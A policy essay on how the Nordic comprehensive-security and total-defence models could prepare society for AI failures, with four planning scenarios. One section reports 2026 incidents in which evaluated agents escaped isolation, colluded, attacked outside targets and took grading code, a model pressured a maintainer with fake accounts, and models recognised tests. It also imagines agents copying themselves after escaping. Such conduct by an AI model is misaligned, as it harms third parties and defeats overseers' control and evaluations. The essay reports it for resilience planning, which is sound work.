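# Preparing a whole society for failures of advanced AI: what the Nordic model of comprehensive security offers and where it falls short

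## How the Nordic countries prepare for crises, and why AI raises the question

Comprehensive security is the Finnish model in which authorities, business, organisations and citizens together keep society's vital functions running in all situations. Sweden, Norway and Denmark use an older term, total defence, for planning a country's military and civil defence as one. Both are based on the premise that a war or grave crisis affects far more than the armed forces and emergency services, including power, payments, food, hospitals and people's willingness to carry on, and that private companies run many of these services. The Nordic countries therefore assign tasks to nearly everyone in advance.

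The Nordic countries developed these systems to prepare for war and, later, for pandemics, accidents and sabotage. Failures of advanced AI are a newer concern. Attackers can use an AI model to break into a power company, and a fault in one model can affect every hospital and bank that relies on it. Preparing the whole of society looks like a promising place to start, though parts of the Nordic systems may not work for AI failures because they were designed for other threats.

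### From total war to total defence

Pursiainen (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Contemporary Total Defence*, traces the idea to the experience of total war, in which the home front became a target along with the battlefield. The early civil measures were air-raid precautions, shelters and warning systems. Cold War governments added plans for large evacuations in case of a nuclear attack. Small and non-aligned states took the idea furthest. Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia rejected offensive doctrines and tried to make up for their vulnerability by mobilising society to protect territory, infrastructure and vital services.

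After 1990 the threat of invasion receded, and governments planned less for it. They turned to civil protection, meaning the handling of accidents and natural disasters, and to a broader idea that Nordic officials called societal security. Larsson and Rhinard, in *Nordic Societal Security*, describe this idea as protecting a society's core values from a wide range of threats, intentional or not. In practice, these included terrorism, infrastructure breakdowns, IT breaches, disinformation and even migration. Sweden and Norway phased out their total defence systems in these years, but Finland kept conscription and its civil defence infrastructure and built comprehensive security on top of them.

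Russia's interventions in Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 revived total defence. Pursiainen now classes Finland as a "sustainer", Sweden and Norway as "rebuilders", and Denmark as a former practitioner that is reconsidering. Although the model has a long history, anyone who applies it to AI will be drawing on mostly recent research. Of the 65 English-language articles and chapters Pursiainen found from 2000 to 2025 with "total defence" in the title, 59 date from 2020 or later.

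Total defence differs from ordinary disaster management partly because it has to assume an enemy who, unlike a flood, looks for weak points. It also has a broader aim. Besides helping the people a disaster has hit, as a rescue service does, it has to keep the power on and the government working, for months if necessary, so firms and citizens need standing roles.

In practice, total defence overlaps with preparedness for civilian emergencies. Lackenbauer (2026), in *Nordic Approaches to Total Defence and Comprehensive Security*, quotes a definition from Norway's civil protection directorate that limits total defence to mutual support between the armed forces and civil society in security crises and armed conflict. Yet the Norwegian Government also uses total defence resources for natural disasters and major accidents.

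The Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025) draws a more useful distinction, between disruptions and crises. Disruptions are frequent and limited, like a short power cut or a temporary halt in payments, and authorities can often resolve them by following an existing plan. Crises, such as a pandemic or a military attack, are rare and complex and threaten society's functions or existence, and existing plans are seldom enough to deal with them. Ordinary emergency management deals mostly with disruptions, but comprehensive security has to cover both, including disruptions that become crises because they are handled badly.

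### The Finnish system

The Nordic countries prepare for crises in a similar way, and Finland is the fullest example. Planners identify the functions that society cannot do without. In a crisis, each authority remains responsible for whatever it runs in normal times. Firms and citizens also have roles. The country stockpiles what it might run short of, practises its plans, and reports on the results.

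Finland first set out this approach in 2003, in a strategy for securing vital functions that described threat scenarios and assigned tasks to the ministries. The 2006 edition focused on managing disruptions. In 2010 the government renamed it the Security Strategy for Society and brought in non-governmental organisations. The 2017 edition completed the shift from a state-centred approach to one that involves the whole of society. The current edition, which the government adopted on 16 January 2025, extends the strategy beyond preparing for threats to responding once they become real.

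The strategy names seven vital functions:

- Leadership, which means that those in charge at every level can form a picture of events, decide and coordinate.
- International and EU activities, including the ties through which Finland gives and receives help.
- Defence capability.
- Internal security, from crime prevention to accidents and environmental damage.
- Economy, infrastructure and security of supply, which takes in public finances, payments, energy, communications, data, transport, food and water.
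- Functional capacity of the population and services, chiefly health care, social security and education.
- Psychological resilience, the ability of people and communities to bear the strain of a crisis and recover from it.

These headings are broad and depend heavily on one another. Below them are 56 strategic tasks, according to the Security Committee's *Concept for comprehensive security* (2025). The tasks include safeguarding energy supply, holding elections and preparing for biological threats. Each has at least one responsible ministry, and if there are several, the first one listed coordinates the work and compiles the reports. One task concerns the cooperation model for cybersecurity, but none has AI in its title. AI failures still fall within the system, since an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, for example, is a threat to energy supply, but no ministry has AI failure as a named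 task.

The strategy creates no new duties. According to the Finnish Government, it describes existing responsibilities. The legal duties come from the Rescue Act, many laws for particular sectors, and the Emergency Powers Act, which requires public bodies to prepare to keep operating in emergency conditions. If those laws do not cover a risk, the strategy does not oblige anyone to prepare for it.

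Finns call the rule for who leads in a crisis the competent authority principle. The body that runs a service in normal times also leads when the service fails. It relies on its ordinary powers and usual organisation as far as possible, and other bodies support it. Staff can then use procedures they know, and nobody has to hand over control during the crisis. The principle works less well when no body is clearly responsible for an event, or when several ministries are.

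The Security Committee exists largely for that second problem. The committee says it started work in February 2013 under a government decree, has 20 members and 4 experts, and meets about once a month. Its *Members* lists the top civil servants of the ministries, the heads of the police, defence command, border guard, customs and security intelligence, and the chief executive of the National Emergency Supply Agency. No AI or cloud company has a seat. The committee sits at the Ministry of Defence and does not command anyone. According to its *Operation and responsibilities*, it assists the government and the ministries, and acts as a specialist body in an emergency.

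Below it, every ministry has a full-time or part-time preparedness manager. These managers meet regularly, and in an incident they can also hold an extraordinary meeting, chaired by the Government Security Manager, to work out how other authorities can help the one responsible for solving the crisis.

Businesses are involved because they own and operate most of Finland's critical infrastructure, services and production. The National Emergency Supply Organisation, a network of companies and authorities, coordinates their preparations, and stockpiling essential goods is part of the same work on security of supply. Citizens have a constitutional right to security and, according to the strategy, a responsibility to prepare as far as they are able. Joint exercises bring the different parts of the system together and expose gaps in plans and resources. Each year the government receives a Security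 Report for Society, which describes the current situation.

In its strategy, the Finnish Government accepts that threats are too varied to plan for each one separately, and it emphasizes general resilience, the capacity to cope with events that no one foresaw. This matters for AI because a country that can keep its hospitals running through a cyberattack is already partly prepared for the failure of an AI model, whatever the cause.

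Finland is still expanding its preparedness system. Valtioneuvosto's *Yhteiskunnan häiriönsietokyvyn kannalta kriittisten toimijoiden määrittäminen valmistumassa* (2026), a government notice in Finnish, gave ministries until 17 July 2026 to designate the critical entities in their sectors under a law that implements an EU directive. A critical entity is an organisation with a legal duty to keep an essential service resilient. In May 2026 the government also adopted its first National Security Concept, which runs to 2035 and concentrates on the most serious threats, according to Report.az's *Government of Finland issues resolution on National Security Concept* (2026).

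### Sweden, Norway and Denmark

Sweden has one lead agency for civil defence, the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency. The agency's *Our mission* describes its job as leading, guiding and coordinating civil defence, which covers safeguarding the most important public services, contributing to military defence within NATO, protecting civilians, and maintaining the will to defend the country. The government formed the agency in 2009 from parts of three older bodies, and moved psychological defence to a separate agency in 2022. The lead agency was called the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB) until 1 January 2026.

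The new name reflects a change of emphasis. In BB.LV's *Preparing for War, the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency Changed Its Name* (2026), the director general explains that the agency now concentrates more on preparing society for war than for disasters, although its tasks stay the same in practice. Sweden's 1992 act on total defence likewise defines total defence as the activity needed to prepare the country for war. An accidental fault in a widely used AI model fits this focus on war less well than a hostile attack does.

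Responsibility for cyber incidents has also changed hands. The agency's cyber operations moved to the signals intelligence agency, which houses the National Cybersecurity Centre, on 1 July 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *The cyber operations have been consolidated at FRA*. One agency would presumably now handle an AI-enabled attack, and another would handle its effects on daily life.

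In Norway, the responsible ministries do more of the preparedness work themselves. The Norwegian Government set out the current reform in its white paper on total preparedness, from the 2024–2025 parliamentary session. The white paper followed a commission that the government had appointed in January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It aims for a civil society that can deal with crisis or war, withstand hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation), and support military efforts.

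Norway plans a preparedness council for each critical area of society. The responsible ministry chairs the council, businesses and voluntary organisations take part, and every year the council helps assess the area's vulnerability. The Ministry of Justice and Public Security then combines the assessments for the whole government. Every municipality will need to have or join a local council. The plan also includes a long-term programme for civil preparedness and a new security act for organisations that matter to society, with common requirements for peace, crisis and war.

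The Norwegian Government lists AI among technologies that challenge preparedness "in ways we cannot fully comprehend". Its seven strategic priorities include cyber resilience and security of supply, but none mentions AI.

Denmark's system is the least integrated of the four. Denmark created a Ministry of Resilience and Preparedness in August 2024, and its Emergency Management Act has long required each minister to plan for keeping society's functions going in their own area. But Pursiainen, drawing on work by the researcher Obling, finds that Denmark still lacks a unified concept that joins military and non-military means.

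"The Nordic model" is therefore a convenient label. Larsson and Rhinard tested the assumption that the four countries think alike about security and found that differences were as common as similarities. Other countries can still learn from the shared pattern, but the institutions are not interchangeable. A country that copied Finland's committee, which meets monthly, would gain little without Finland's laws and supply network.

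### Four kinds of AI failure

An AI failure is any event in which an AI system's misuse, malfunction, uncontrolled action or sudden absence disrupts society. A chatbot that invents a court ruling has malfunctioned, but the effects may be limited to one lawyer's case. The same fault becomes a concern for crisis planners if it affects thousands of decisions on welfare benefits in one morning.

The evidence is strongest for misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025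 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon.

Loss of control means an AI system operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they examined lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as autonomous operation. Their evidence predates December 2025, so planners should not assume the judgement holds for later systems. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected in testing.

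A shared malfunction, which engineers call a common-cause failure, is a fault that affects many users at once because they rely on the same model or supplier. Having several providers does not necessarily protect against it, since three hospitals with software from three different vendors may all depend on the same model. How fast anyone can repair the fault depends on the kind of model. A company that hosts its own model can send a fix to all users at once, but an update can also introduce a new fault for all of them. Users download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, so the developer cannot make anyone install a fix, and whoever builds on such a model inherits its flaws.

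Another kind of failure is loss of service, in which an AI system that was working properly becomes unavailable. This can happen when a data centre fails, a provider goes bankrupt, a foreign government blocks exports, or a regulator orders a model offline. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate category for sudden loss of service. It is more a concern for planners than for safety researchers, because the danger comes from dependence on the AI rather than from anything the model does. It may be the most familiar of the four to Nordic planners, since it resembles a fuel shortage.

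Real events will mix these kinds. The most likely mixture is a hijacking or loss of control followed by an outage, because the quickest way to stop the AI system may be to switch it off, and everyone who depended on it for legitimate work then loses the service. Authorities who have not prepared for the outage will hesitate to switch the system off.

The definition excludes slower harms, such as the job losses and the weakening of people's own judgement that Bengio and colleagues also discuss. These may prove just as serious, but they build up over years, and crisis planning suits events that arrive quickly. Finland's National Risk Assessment has a similar limit.

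### Why prepare society as well as the models

Most work on AI safety tries to stop failures at the source, by testing models, training them to refuse harmful requests and monitoring their use. There is a case for doing more because these measures fall short. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and its safeguards are easier to remove than those of a closed model.

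The second part of the argument would hold even if every developer did a good job. Some risks arise only when AI systems interact with other systems, institutions and people, and no single developer can control those risks. For example, emergency callers can still be left waiting if a dispatch service uses a safe model but is badly designed.

So some incidents will get through, and the damage will then depend on the society they hit. Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, multi-factor authentication helps an organisation resist. Splitting the network into segments helps it absorb the attack, because staff can isolate the infected part while backups carry critical operations. Offline copies of data allow it to recover without paying a ransom, and reporting the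 incident helps others adapt. Similar measures for a biological attack include screening orders for synthetic DNA, early detection networks, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, and stronger international rules.

Little on that list is specific to AI, and the Finnish pairing of preparedness and response covers much of the same ground, which is the best argument for starting from a Nordic system. The functions also have to recover together. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A plan for AI failures that one ministry writes alone could go wrong in the same way.

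Investment in AI-based defence may also help attackers, because they can use the same tools to find software flaws. Bengio and colleagues regard the balance between attack and defence as uncertain. They also call current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. The more serious problem is that there is little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI-related harms, and the examples above come from experience with other hazards. Research on disasters, climate and health does suggest that resilience measures reduce vulnerability and improve recovery. It is reasonable to bet that this also holds for AI, but it has not been established.

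Funding for resilience is also small compared with what companies spend on building AI. The UK AI Security Institute has offered grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects that safeguard societal systems. Microsoft and OpenAI run a joint resilience fund of $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that also covers causes other than resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate data centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to incentives, because the benefits of resilience are spread across society and no single company gains enough to pay for it. Nordic governments have for decades used laws and public money to address the same problem with grain, fuel and shelters.

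Planners can count grain and fuel, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it is hard to design targeted measures for AI without a clear understanding of which risks are most likely or would do the most damage.

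## Choosing which AI failures to plan for

Planners seldom know which threat will come first or do the most damage, so Nordic governments write scenarios, which are invented accounts of a crisis detailed enough for a hospital or a power company to check its plans against. The method can work for AI too, but an AI scenario has to specify some things that a flood or war scenario can leave open.

### From a threat to a scenario

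Choosing which failures to plan for starts with a national risk assessment. The Finnish Ministry of the Interior's *National risk assessment 2023* (2023) covers relatively sudden incidents that would force authorities out of their normal routines, or even lead Finland to ask other countries for help. It identifies risks with a wide national impact and assesses each by its effect on the vital functions.

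The ministry (Sisäministeriö) appointed a working group for the 2026 edition, and *Kansallista riskiarviota 2026 valmistelevan työryhmän asettaminen* (2025) sets out the group's tasks. The group first assessed risks to critical infrastructure, as an EU directive requires, and then used the public parts of that work to revise the general assessment. Its members came from every ministry and from agencies such as the security intelligence service, the police and the National Emergency Supply Agency. Voluntary organisations had a representative for the second phase. Companies had no seats, although the group could call in experts. Their absence is a weakness in assessing AI risks, because developers know most about what their newest models can do.

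Before people can rehearse their response to a threat, planners have to turn it into a sequence of events. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Scenario on the use of military force against Finland* (2026) does this. It starts from a ceasefire in Ukraine and growing Russian pressure on Finland, and divides what follows into four stages: a crisis of up to three months, a serious disruption until month six, an escalation until month twelve, and then a war of attrition. For each stage, it describes what fails. In the first, cyberattacks disrupt electricity generation, several undersea cables fail at once and medicines run short. Banks can still pay each other, but their customers have trouble with card payments and online identification. That detail would be useful to a bank that had planned only for a general payments failure.

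The agency also matches the kind of response to the severity of the disruption. A company normally copes alone with a disruption to its own business. If the disruption lasts a long time or hits several companies at once, companies and the authorities work together, but the state does not take control. In the most serious cases the state steps in, for example by releasing emergency stockpiles or using emergency powers.

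Users of the scenario have to accept its assumptions while working with it, however unlikely they seem. The agency calls it "a tool – not a prediction" and treats any disagreement as a clue to what people take for granted. A rule to accept the scenario's assumptions would help with AI, because a meeting about loss of control can easily turn into an argument over whether loss of control is possible.

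Finland deliberately chose an extreme case. The agency reasons that a broad set of capabilities built for the worst will also help with smaller disruptions and with events nobody identified in advance. Estonia's Government Office, Riigikantselei, instead bases its assessment of impacts on the most likely crisis scenarios, those that officials can reasonably foresee. Applied to AI, the Estonian rule would produce scenarios about cyberattacks and outages and probably none about loss of control. The Finnish rule would include loss of control but could draw attention away from the attacks that organisations face every week. A small set of scenarios can include both types, as long as planners label them.

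Some scenarios describe a whole future world rather than a specific event. Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, used more than 200 experts, two surveys and eight workshops to produce *Cybersecurity scenarios 2035* (2026). The team picked eight drivers of change, such as geopolitics and AI, listed several ways each could develop, and combined these into four worlds. In one of them, large language models have disappointed their investors and AI agents handle everyday tasks with little autonomy. Traficom started this work in autumn 2024, and that world already looks less likely given the agents of 2026. Scenarios like these can help test a long-term investment, but a hospital needs a specific event to plan for, with a date and a list of what has stopped working.

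A scenario for an AI failure should cover five things. The cause matters because attackers, unlike software faults, adapt to defences. Responders may not know the cause for days, so the scenario should also include when they learn it. Warning time determines which measures are still possible. The number of sectors hit at once determines whether they can help each other, since a hospital cannot borrow IT staff from a neighbour with the same problem. Duration matters because people can improvise for a day, but over several months they tire and run out of money, although they also adapt.

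The last item is whether responders lose their own tools. Planners of other emergencies can more often ignore this, because a fire, for example, does not usually disable the fire engines. But a cyber team that uses an AI model to sort its alerts may lose that help when the model fails, or may keep using the model while it gives wrong answers.

### What Nordic governments say about AI

Finland published its new national risk assessment on 2 November 2026. According to Demokraatti's *Riskiarvio* (2026), it concludes that Finland would get through one or two separate crises fairly lightly, but that several at once could bring down parts of society surprisingly easily. In one example, a cyberattack or sabotage of the power grid causes long power cuts. Payments and data traffic fail next, and then logistics and water supply start to falter. Each crisis does more damage when people have had less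 time to make repairs after the previous one.

Press coverage of the assessment mentions AI mainly in connection with hostile acts. Suomenmaa's *Kansallinen riskiarvio tuo esiin datakeskuksiin liittyvän terroriuhan* (2026) reports that the assessment lists an increase in cyberattacks among the wide-ranging threats from AI and raises a terrorist threat to data centres. Veli-Pekka Kivimäki of the security intelligence service told reporters that AI allows more and faster cyber activity, and that the race between attackers and defenders is speeding up. A ministry could still use the assessment to plan for accidents, since the chain of failures from power to payments to water would look much the same if a faulty model had started it.

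The assessment is a foresight tool that proposes no measures, as Demokraatti notes, so each ministry will have to work out its own.

Finland's foreign minister appointed a group of experts in September to study what AI means for foreign and security policy, and the group delivered its report on 30 November. Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026) reports that one of the group's recommendations is to prepare 50 sites that data centre projects can lease. More computing capacity at home could make Finland less dependent on other countries. *Tutkijat varoittavat Suomea tekoälyriippuvuudesta* (Jarmala, 2026) reports that researchers warned of this dependence in August, saying that private and often foreign operators run many of Finland's critical digital services and that risk management is not keeping up. However, every new site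 also needs protection from terrorist attacks.

On 13 November 2026 Norway's digitalisation ministry also announced a fast-working expert group to assess what AI means for the country's fundamental security interests. The ministry's reason is that rapid progress in AI brings new threats as well as opportunities (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). Such a group can work faster than Norway's planned yearly assessments, but its findings will do little good unless the preparedness councils for health, power and other sectors use them.

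Sweden's planning is the most concrete and the most focused on war. Its civil defence agency and armed forces have jointly written seven scenarios that every sector must be ready for, according to Daily Baltic's *Sweden prepares society for war with seven-scenario plan* (2026). The goal is for society to withstand a full-scale war for at least three months. AI planners could borrow that figure and ask whether a service could run for three months without its AI, which is a harder and more useful test than asking whether it has a backup.

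### The evidence for each kind of failure

Misuse has the best evidence, and most of it concerns cyberattacks. CyberScoop (November 2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com (November 2026) reports in *Double Trouble*. Many of these are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek (December 2026), in *FBI issues new warning over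 AI cyberattacks...*

The Nordic figures are harder to interpret. In June, Traficom's *Cybersecurity in the first half of 2026* (2026) described the situation in Finland as stable, although attackers were using AI to find flaws and write convincing messages. By late October, Norway had reported that successful attacks had tripled in six months, according to Euronews' *Norway says 'successful' cyberattacks have tripled in last six months* (2026). The timing matches the rise elsewhere, but the Norwegian figure covers all successful attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

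The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and it said good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Planners therefore need a scenario with many ordinary attacks at the same time, rather than an exotic AI weapon, because these would exhaust the people who respond.

Two incidents in July 2026 changed the evidence on loss of control. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to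 an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The second incident happened during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. The institute later replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model's answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs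 also more often included statements that they were being tested, so their better behaviour is hard to interpret. Anthropic notes in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

Neither case amounts to loss of control in the full sense, where nobody has a clear way to regain it. Both began in tests, and the second took place under conditions that ordinary users would not have. But agents did attack outsiders without being told to, and large numbers of them worked together to do it, so planners can no longer treat either as speculation. In both cases the target was an organisation or person with no part in the test, so a Nordic university or software company could be the next target even if it is not a customer of the developer.

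The closest precedent for a shared malfunction comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, and computers in airlines, hospitals and banks crashed within hours. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. This small share caused widespread disruption because so many of the computers belonged to organisations that run essential services.

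Norway's national security authority (NSM) calls this kind of exposure concentration risk. In *Risiko 2026* (2026), it explains that each purchase from a dominant foreign supplier may be sensible, but these purchases together make the country vulnerable. An AI failure could be harder to notice than the computer crashes caused by the CrowdStrike update, because a model with a new fault may go on giving fluent answers. Attackers can cause the same effect. Traficom reports that they may feed AI systems false information to produce wrong decisions or weaken security controls. This is an argument by analogy, since no AI fault has yet disrupted several essential services at once as the CrowdStrike update did.

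Planners preparing for loss of service can use measurements from the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025. According to Amazon's summary, a software defect emptied the address record for a widely used database, so customers' programs in one US region could no longer find it. Engineers repaired the record in under three hours, but full recovery took about 15 hours because other Amazon services depended on the database and had built up a backlog. A plan based on the repair time alone would have underestimated the disruption by about 12 hours. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted more than 17 million user reports about over 3,500 companies. Although the fault was in Virginia, customers of Lloyds Bank and users of the tax authority's website in Britain also had trouble.

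### How much warning there will be

Warning can mean notice that attackers will soon have a new capability, notice of a specific software flaw, or notice of the event itself, and the lead times differ by months.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. When a closed model shows a new ability to break into systems, planners can expect an open-weight model to match it about half a year later, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. That is enough time to replace old equipment in a few critical places or to drill a response, but not enough for most public procurement.

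Governments should not rely on having the whole six months. Attackers can buy resold access to a closed model, as the British agency has seen, instead of waiting for an open one. Governments also use up some of that time finding out what the closed model can do. A developer could give them more time by warning them before release.

Finland's risk assessments come out much less often. The previous edition came out in February 2023, 45 months before the new one, which is about seven times the gap that Epoch AI measured. The Ministry of the Interior (Sisäministeriö) seems to have seen the problem, because it asked the working group for an assessment in separate parts that officials can update flexibly. An AI part would need an update at least every six months.

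Defenders get much less warning of a specific software flaw. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine by Estonian officials and industry experts, reports that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes to hours. Traficom finds that exploitation sometimes starts before disclosure, which leaves no warning. A plan that assumes staff will install a fix before an attack will often fail.

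Planners should usually assume that the failure itself will come without notice, as the Amazon outage did. An export ban or a bankruptcy might give customers days or weeks of warning. The slowest case is a long campaign of hostile pressure, which Finland's assessment rates as the hardest to counter, partly because it has no clear starting point.

A warning also helps only those who have already decided how to respond to it. Norwegian law requires organisations that matter to national security to plan extra measures they can activate quickly when the risk rises, such as stricter access control or temporary backup systems. In its inspections, the Norwegian National Security Authority (NSM) found that these organisations often have no such plans. Many would therefore gain little from a warning, whether it came six days or six months ahead.

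Official forecasts can also lag behind events. On 3 November the UK's cyber chief warned that AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure were likely by 2028, according to Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks by 2028, cyber chief warns* (2026). A month later, the FBI warned that such campaigns were already under way worldwide. The FBI was describing attempts, not a successful attack on a national grid, but 2028 is still too late a date to plan around.

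### Four planning scenarios

The scenarios below are imaginary. How long each one lasts and how many sectors it involves are planning assumptions, and a country using the scenarios should substitute its own.

The misuse scenario begins in January, during a long frost. Several criminal groups and one hostile state use AI agents to attack hundreds of Nordic organisations in the same week. Authorities have known for months that attacks were increasing, but most victims get only a few hours' notice of the flaws being exploited. Systems go down in power, banking, health care, telecommunications and local government. Most organisations restore their essential services within three weeks. But new waves of attacks continue for three months, and each one hits some organisations that are still repairing damage from the last. The national cyber centre cannot keep track of the attacks, private response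 firms have no spare staff, and some responders have lost their own email accounts.

This scenario is based mostly on actual events. The British, Japanese and American warnings support its volume of attacks and choice of targets, and compromised email accounts were among the most visible problems Traficom recorded in early 2026. The claim that so many attacks could succeed in one week and reach the power supply is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

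In the loss-of-control scenario, a foreign frontier developer calls the cyber centre with the first warning that agents escaped from one of its tests nine days earlier. Copies are running on computers at a Nordic university and a hosting company, and the developer does not know how many exist or what they are trying to do. So far only research and IT services are affected, but the hosting company's customers include hospitals and a water utility. Responders need ten days to remove every copy they can find, and for three months they cannot be sure that they found them all. They have to assume that the agents can read their messages, and they stop using AI tools built on the same model.

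The first half of this scenario has largely happened. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that agents can escape isolation, cooperate with each other and attack an outsider. The second half still rests on argument, because neither METR nor the UK institute describes agents that kept copies of themselves running for days after people tried to stop them.

The shared malfunction starts on a Monday with a routine update to a model that many software vendors build on. The updated model misjudges a certain type of case, so banks block legitimate payments, a benefits agency refuses valid claims, and hospitals place some urgent referrals too low in the queue. There is no warning, and each organisation sees only a few odd decisions, so four days pass before anyone connects them. The government's analysts are slow to see the pattern because their own tool uses the same model. The provider then restores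 the old version within a day, but staff in the three sectors spend six weeks finding and correcting the wrong decisions.

Of the four scenarios, this one relies most on argument. CrowdStrike's update shows that a single supplier can disrupt many sectors in one morning, but engineers noticed that failure at once. This scenario is worth running because its errors go undetected for four days, which has no precedent on this scale.

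Loss of service needs a short and a long version. In the short one, a fault at a large cloud provider strikes without warning at nine in the morning and makes the most widely used AI models unavailable for 15 hours. In the long one, an attack destroys part of a data centre site, and the provider's home government orders it to serve domestic customers first. Nordic customers get 48 hours' notice, then lose service for three months. Both versions affect every sector that uses the models. Crisis staff also lose the tools they use to translate messages and summarise reports.

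The short version is close to what happened at Amazon. The long version rests on argument, though it draws on official concerns. Finland's risk assessment covers attacks on data centres and warns that states can use technological dependence for extortion. The length of the long version comes from Sweden's endurance goal.

Given the Finnish finding about crises that pile up, planners should also run the scenarios together and vary the time between them. A municipality that copes when the long outage comes two months after the misuse scenario may not cope when it comes one week after. Comparing the two results shows how much repair capacity the municipality lacks. The loss-of-control scenario can also lead directly to the long outage if the developer withdraws the model.

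### Named scenarios or any cause

There is a reasonable case for preparing for the effects of failures instead of planning for specific AI failures. NSM points out that an incident can have the same consequences whether an attacker, a technical fault or a human mistake caused it, and tells organisations to know what they need to protect, reduce their weaknesses and build backups. A hospital that loses its records system needs the same paper forms whatever the cause. Preparing for effects is also cheaper than keeping a separate plan for each threat, and it covers threats nobody has thought of. Finland's security strategy also emphasises general resilience.

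Mikael Frisell, who heads Sweden's civil defence agency, goes further. According to Daily Baltic, he argues that a society prepared for full-scale war will certainly handle peacetime crises, but one prepared only for peacetime crises could never repel an invasion. His argument is convincing for anything that depends on quantity. Generators, trained staff and stored medicines that would last through a war will also last through an AI outage.

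Planning for any cause is less convincing where AI failures differ in kind from other crises. Even an organisation with excellent wartime plans could go wrong in three ways. First, people may not notice a shared malfunction until thousands of wrong decisions have gone out, whereas Swedish planners can expect to notice an invasion. Second, most continuity plans aim to restore the failed system as fast as possible, which could be a mistake after a loss of control because that system may be the source of the problem. Third, a plan for any cause usually assumes that the responders' tools still work.

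Named scenarios have a drawback too, because people prepare for the specific events described rather than for a wider range of failures. A ministry that rehearses a January cyberattack for a few years gets good at handling that particular attack. AI scenarios also become outdated quickly, as Traficom's scenario of disappointing language models already has.

Money is better spent on resources that would help whatever the cause of a failure, with a few named scenarios used to find weaknesses in the general plan. Four scenarios are probably enough. The misuse scenario tests whether there are enough people, the long outage tests endurance, and the other two test whether anyone would notice a fault or dare to keep a system off. Neither general resources nor scenarios help with failures from which a society could not recover, so those need to be prevented. For other failures, planners can review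 the scenarios every six months and drop any that has not led at least one organisation to change its plans.

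## Deciding which functions must not fail, and how each would run without AI

Scenarios help only if planners know which services matter, what each one depends on and how long people could manage without it. Planners therefore break a vital function into services, trace what each service depends on, and set a tolerable outage, the longest time the service can be down before the harm becomes unacceptable. They then choose a fallback mode, a rehearsed way of delivering the service at lower capacity without the system that normally delivers it.

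It is best to start from the function rather than the technology. Finland's State Treasury (Valtiokonttori) held workshops on keeping data available in a crisis. Participants concluded that an organisation should first define its important functions and then work out what information those functions need (*Tiedon huoltovarmuus yhteiskunnallisessa päätöksenteossa työpajojen koosteet*, 2026). A hospital that starts by listing its AI tools will probably include the chatbot everyone uses and miss the model inside its referral software.

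### From a vital function to a named organisation

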